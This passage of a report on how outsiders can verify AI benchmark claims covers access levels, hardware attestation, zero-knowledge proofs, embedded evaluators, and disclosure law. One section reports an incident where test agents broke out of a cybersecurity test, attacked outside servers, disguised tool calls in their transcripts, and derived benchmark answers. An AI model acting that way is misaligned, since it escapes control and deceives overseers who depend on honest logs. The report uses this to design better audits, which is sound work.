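No document addressed all five types of contamination. Every system card mentioned some detail of elicitation, but none earned full marks on any item. Angulo and colleagues had predicted that system cards would report elicitation budgets more often than benchmark papers would, but they found that benchmark papers did so more often. The audit may understate what companies disclose, because system cards got no credit for contamination checks on their later tests.

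The percentages are also rough, because the coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight variables. On elicitation, the coders gave the same mark to 48% of the documents. When one coder marked five documents again, kappa between the two attempts was 0.84, so the disagreement between coders probably came more from different readings of the rules than from carelessness.

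In eleven documents, the coders disagreed about whether the description of the scaffold was good enough to identify it. One of the paper's authors settled these disputes by ruling all eleven descriptions incomplete. A looser rule could therefore raise the 13% figure for elicitation considerably.

### What more access adds

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need access to a system's weights and internal computations, and to material such as training data, code and internal test results, as well as the ability to send queries and read answers. One reason is that an auditor who can only query a system can't study its components separately, which is also the difficulty with a closed model's score. They also argue that outside tests can mislead auditors and miss rare failures.

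| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A held-out test, with a promise not to store the questions | How well the deployed system does on new questions | What produced the score, and whether the company keeps its promise |
| Full transcripts and reasoning | Whether the system looked up answers or exploited the grader | Whether the transcripts are complete and genuine |
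| Access like an employee's | What the company's records show about training data, tools and prompts | Whether the auditor saw all the relevant records |
| Running the weights directly | The score without the company's scaffold | What the weights learned from, and whether customers get the same ones |
| Attestation | Which program and weights produced an answer | What the weights learned from |

A held-out test can rule out memorised questions but not a hidden tool, which works just as well on new questions as on old ones. Full transcripts may expose the tool, and they include the raw reasoning that companies normally hide or summarise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. OpenAI notes that METR and Apollo Research have used reasoning records in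 evaluations of its models since GPT-5.

A system that takes control of its test environment can falsify the transcripts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face's servers. Angulo and colleagues summarise an investigation by two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they studied contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately disguised. These disguises were small and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out others that had gone undetected. An auditor therefore also needs records from outside the test environment, such as network logs.

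The same incident shows that blocking the network isn't always enough. The agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its answers, so they could get the answer to any task without breaking out.

An auditor who runs the model's weights also chooses the program around them, so the company can't add a prompt, a tool or extra attempts. The auditor can also save answers as a reference for the identity tests that outsiders use, and can give competing models equal preparation before comparing them. But the weights don't include a readable list of the texts used in training, and the probes that Braun tested couldn't reliably detect even deliberate contamination.

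The best evidence of contamination is in the training data, which an auditor can usually search only inside the company. The search has to cover every stage of training and look for reworded questions as well as exact copies.

### How attestation works

The signed proof used in attestation doesn't reveal the weights. It identifies them by a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A typical arrangement would work like this:

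1. The chip's manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and publishes a certificate that lets anyone verify its signatures.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the program it loads. The program then computes a hash of the weights.
3. The tester sends a question with a new random number, so that the company can't reuse an old proof.
4. The program produces an answer, and the hardware signs a statement that ties together the two hashes, the random number, the question and the answer.
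5. The tester verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved program and weights.

An auditor also has to read the program and confirm that its hash matches. Otherwise the company could get a valid signature for a program that calls a search engine or a calculator. The program must also prevent or record repeated attempts, or the company could generate eight signed answers and send only the best.

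With these precautions, attestation would settle many questions that outsiders can't. Customers could confirm that the model on sale has the same hash as the one that took the test. But a model that memorised the whole test in training would get an equally valid signature. To rule out memorisation, the company would need a similar signed record of each stage of training and the data used in it, which it can't create after training.

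The company also has physical control of the machine. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge the proof, so an auditor may also need to inspect the servers or control access to them.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the chip. The company first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves that those weights produced each answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve, based on zkSNARKs, which are short proofs that keep the underlying data secret. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. That is too much for ordinary use but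 might be practical for an audit.

A tester wouldn't need a proof for every answer. Suppose a company secretly uses another model for 5% of its answers. If the tester picks 60 answers at random after they have all arrived, the chance of picking at least one from the other model is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The company couldn't produce a valid proof for that answer. Like attestation, this check would reveal a substitution but not contamination in training.

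### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

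METR used such access to assess how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

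METR suggested that the gap may exist because the figures for earlier Anthropic models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Outsiders can't measure that kind of tuning, and eleven weeks inside one company didn't settle the question either. Evaluators would need similar access to Anthropic's competitors to make the comparison.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company couldn't share the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

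METR can reduce this problem by telling readers whether the redactions matter. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. In its report on the four companies, METR states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR then know that the redactions don't hide a different conclusion, but they still can't check METR's reasoning.

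Evidence from inside a company also varies in quality. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with staff. Existing documents are usually the best evidence of the three, because nobody wrote them to persuade an evaluator.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR and Apollo Research, and with the AI research organisations Goodfire and Transluce, which will also act as assessors. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief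 executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Evaluators with employee-level access could also check an ordinary benchmark score by examining the settings and logs of the original run, repeating it with the aids switched off, and searching the training data for the questions.

Evaluators' independence depends partly on who pays them. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from inside, though Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

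### What the law requires

Existing rules mainly cover tests for catastrophic risks, so a coding score in a product announcement usually falls outside them.

The most detailed provisions are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and this chapter applies only to the most capable models. Signatories agree to elicit a model's abilities as well as realistic misusers could, and to test it with a scaffold and tools that match what the signatories expect in actual use. The code's examples of rigorous testing include disclosing the test conditions, keeping test data out of training, and inspecting what the model did during the test. Companies send the full report to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only when that is necessary to assess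 or reduce the risks.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't specifically require developers to describe the scaffold, the number of attempts or the contamination checks. They can redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

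US federal guidance on benchmarks is voluntary. NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (January 2026) advises evaluators on choosing tests, running them and reporting the results, and CAISI's guidance on cheating covers leaked answers and grader gaming. Companies have also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Such a pledge doesn't by itself determine what evaluators can see or which test conditions a company must publish.

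### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies object that disclosure would help their competitors. White gave this as a reason for the redactions in METR's report, and it is a serious concern for training methods and computing. The objection is much weaker for most of the facts readers need to interpret a benchmark score. Google and xAI have published the number of samples behind a score, and a competitor gains little from learning that a search tool was switched on.

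For genuinely sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend confidential disclosure. The company gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. The statement should be specific. For example, an auditor could confirm having read the full system prompt and found no benchmark answers in it.

Sharing secrets with auditors also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its public systems in May, trying but failing to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near misses. Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal protections can make deeper access safe enough. One such protection is working on Anthropic's equipment in its offices, as METR's staff do, so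 that the most sensitive data doesn't have to leave the company.

Cost is a weaker objection to publishing a score without aids than to inside evaluation, because the run without aids is often the cheapest. In ARC Prize's test of the o3 preview, for example, the run with fewer samples added less than 1% to the cost of the run with more samples. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in inside evaluation over five years, which few smaller developers could afford. Smaller developers could still fill in a reporting form, such as STREAM's three-page template.

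### Private tests that nobody can inspect

Keeping a test private protects its questions but also hides its mistakes. Because the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were public, outsiders were able to find that many of them were broken. If the tasks had been private, readers would have seen only the scores. A private test's owner may also have a conflict of interest, for instance if it sells services to the companies it ranks.

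In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules, while the design is a definition of the ability being tested and the evidence that the scores reflect it. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, works similarly. Its questions stay secret while they are in use, but the College Board publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades.

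Truong and colleagues also draw on economic research into hidden incentives. A developer that doesn't know how much each skill will count toward its score has a reason to improve all of them, instead of concentrating on the one that would raise the score with the least effort.

Tests of closed AI models are harder to protect than exams, because the tester has to send every question to the company that runs the model. NIST avoids this problem in its face recognition tests by having developers submit their software, which NIST then runs on images the developers never see. AI companies are unlikely to hand over their most valuable weights. Attestation could offer similar protection on a company's own servers, if an auditor confirmed that the approved program kept no copy of the questions.

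Publishing the design wouldn't reveal broken questions, so an independent reviewer still has to read the questions themselves. Reading a random sample may be enough. If 30% of a large private test were broken, a reviewer who checked 100 random questions would usually get an estimate between 21% and 39%. The owner can also publish questions after retiring them. This lets anyone check the old scores, but the owner then has to write new questions for the next round.
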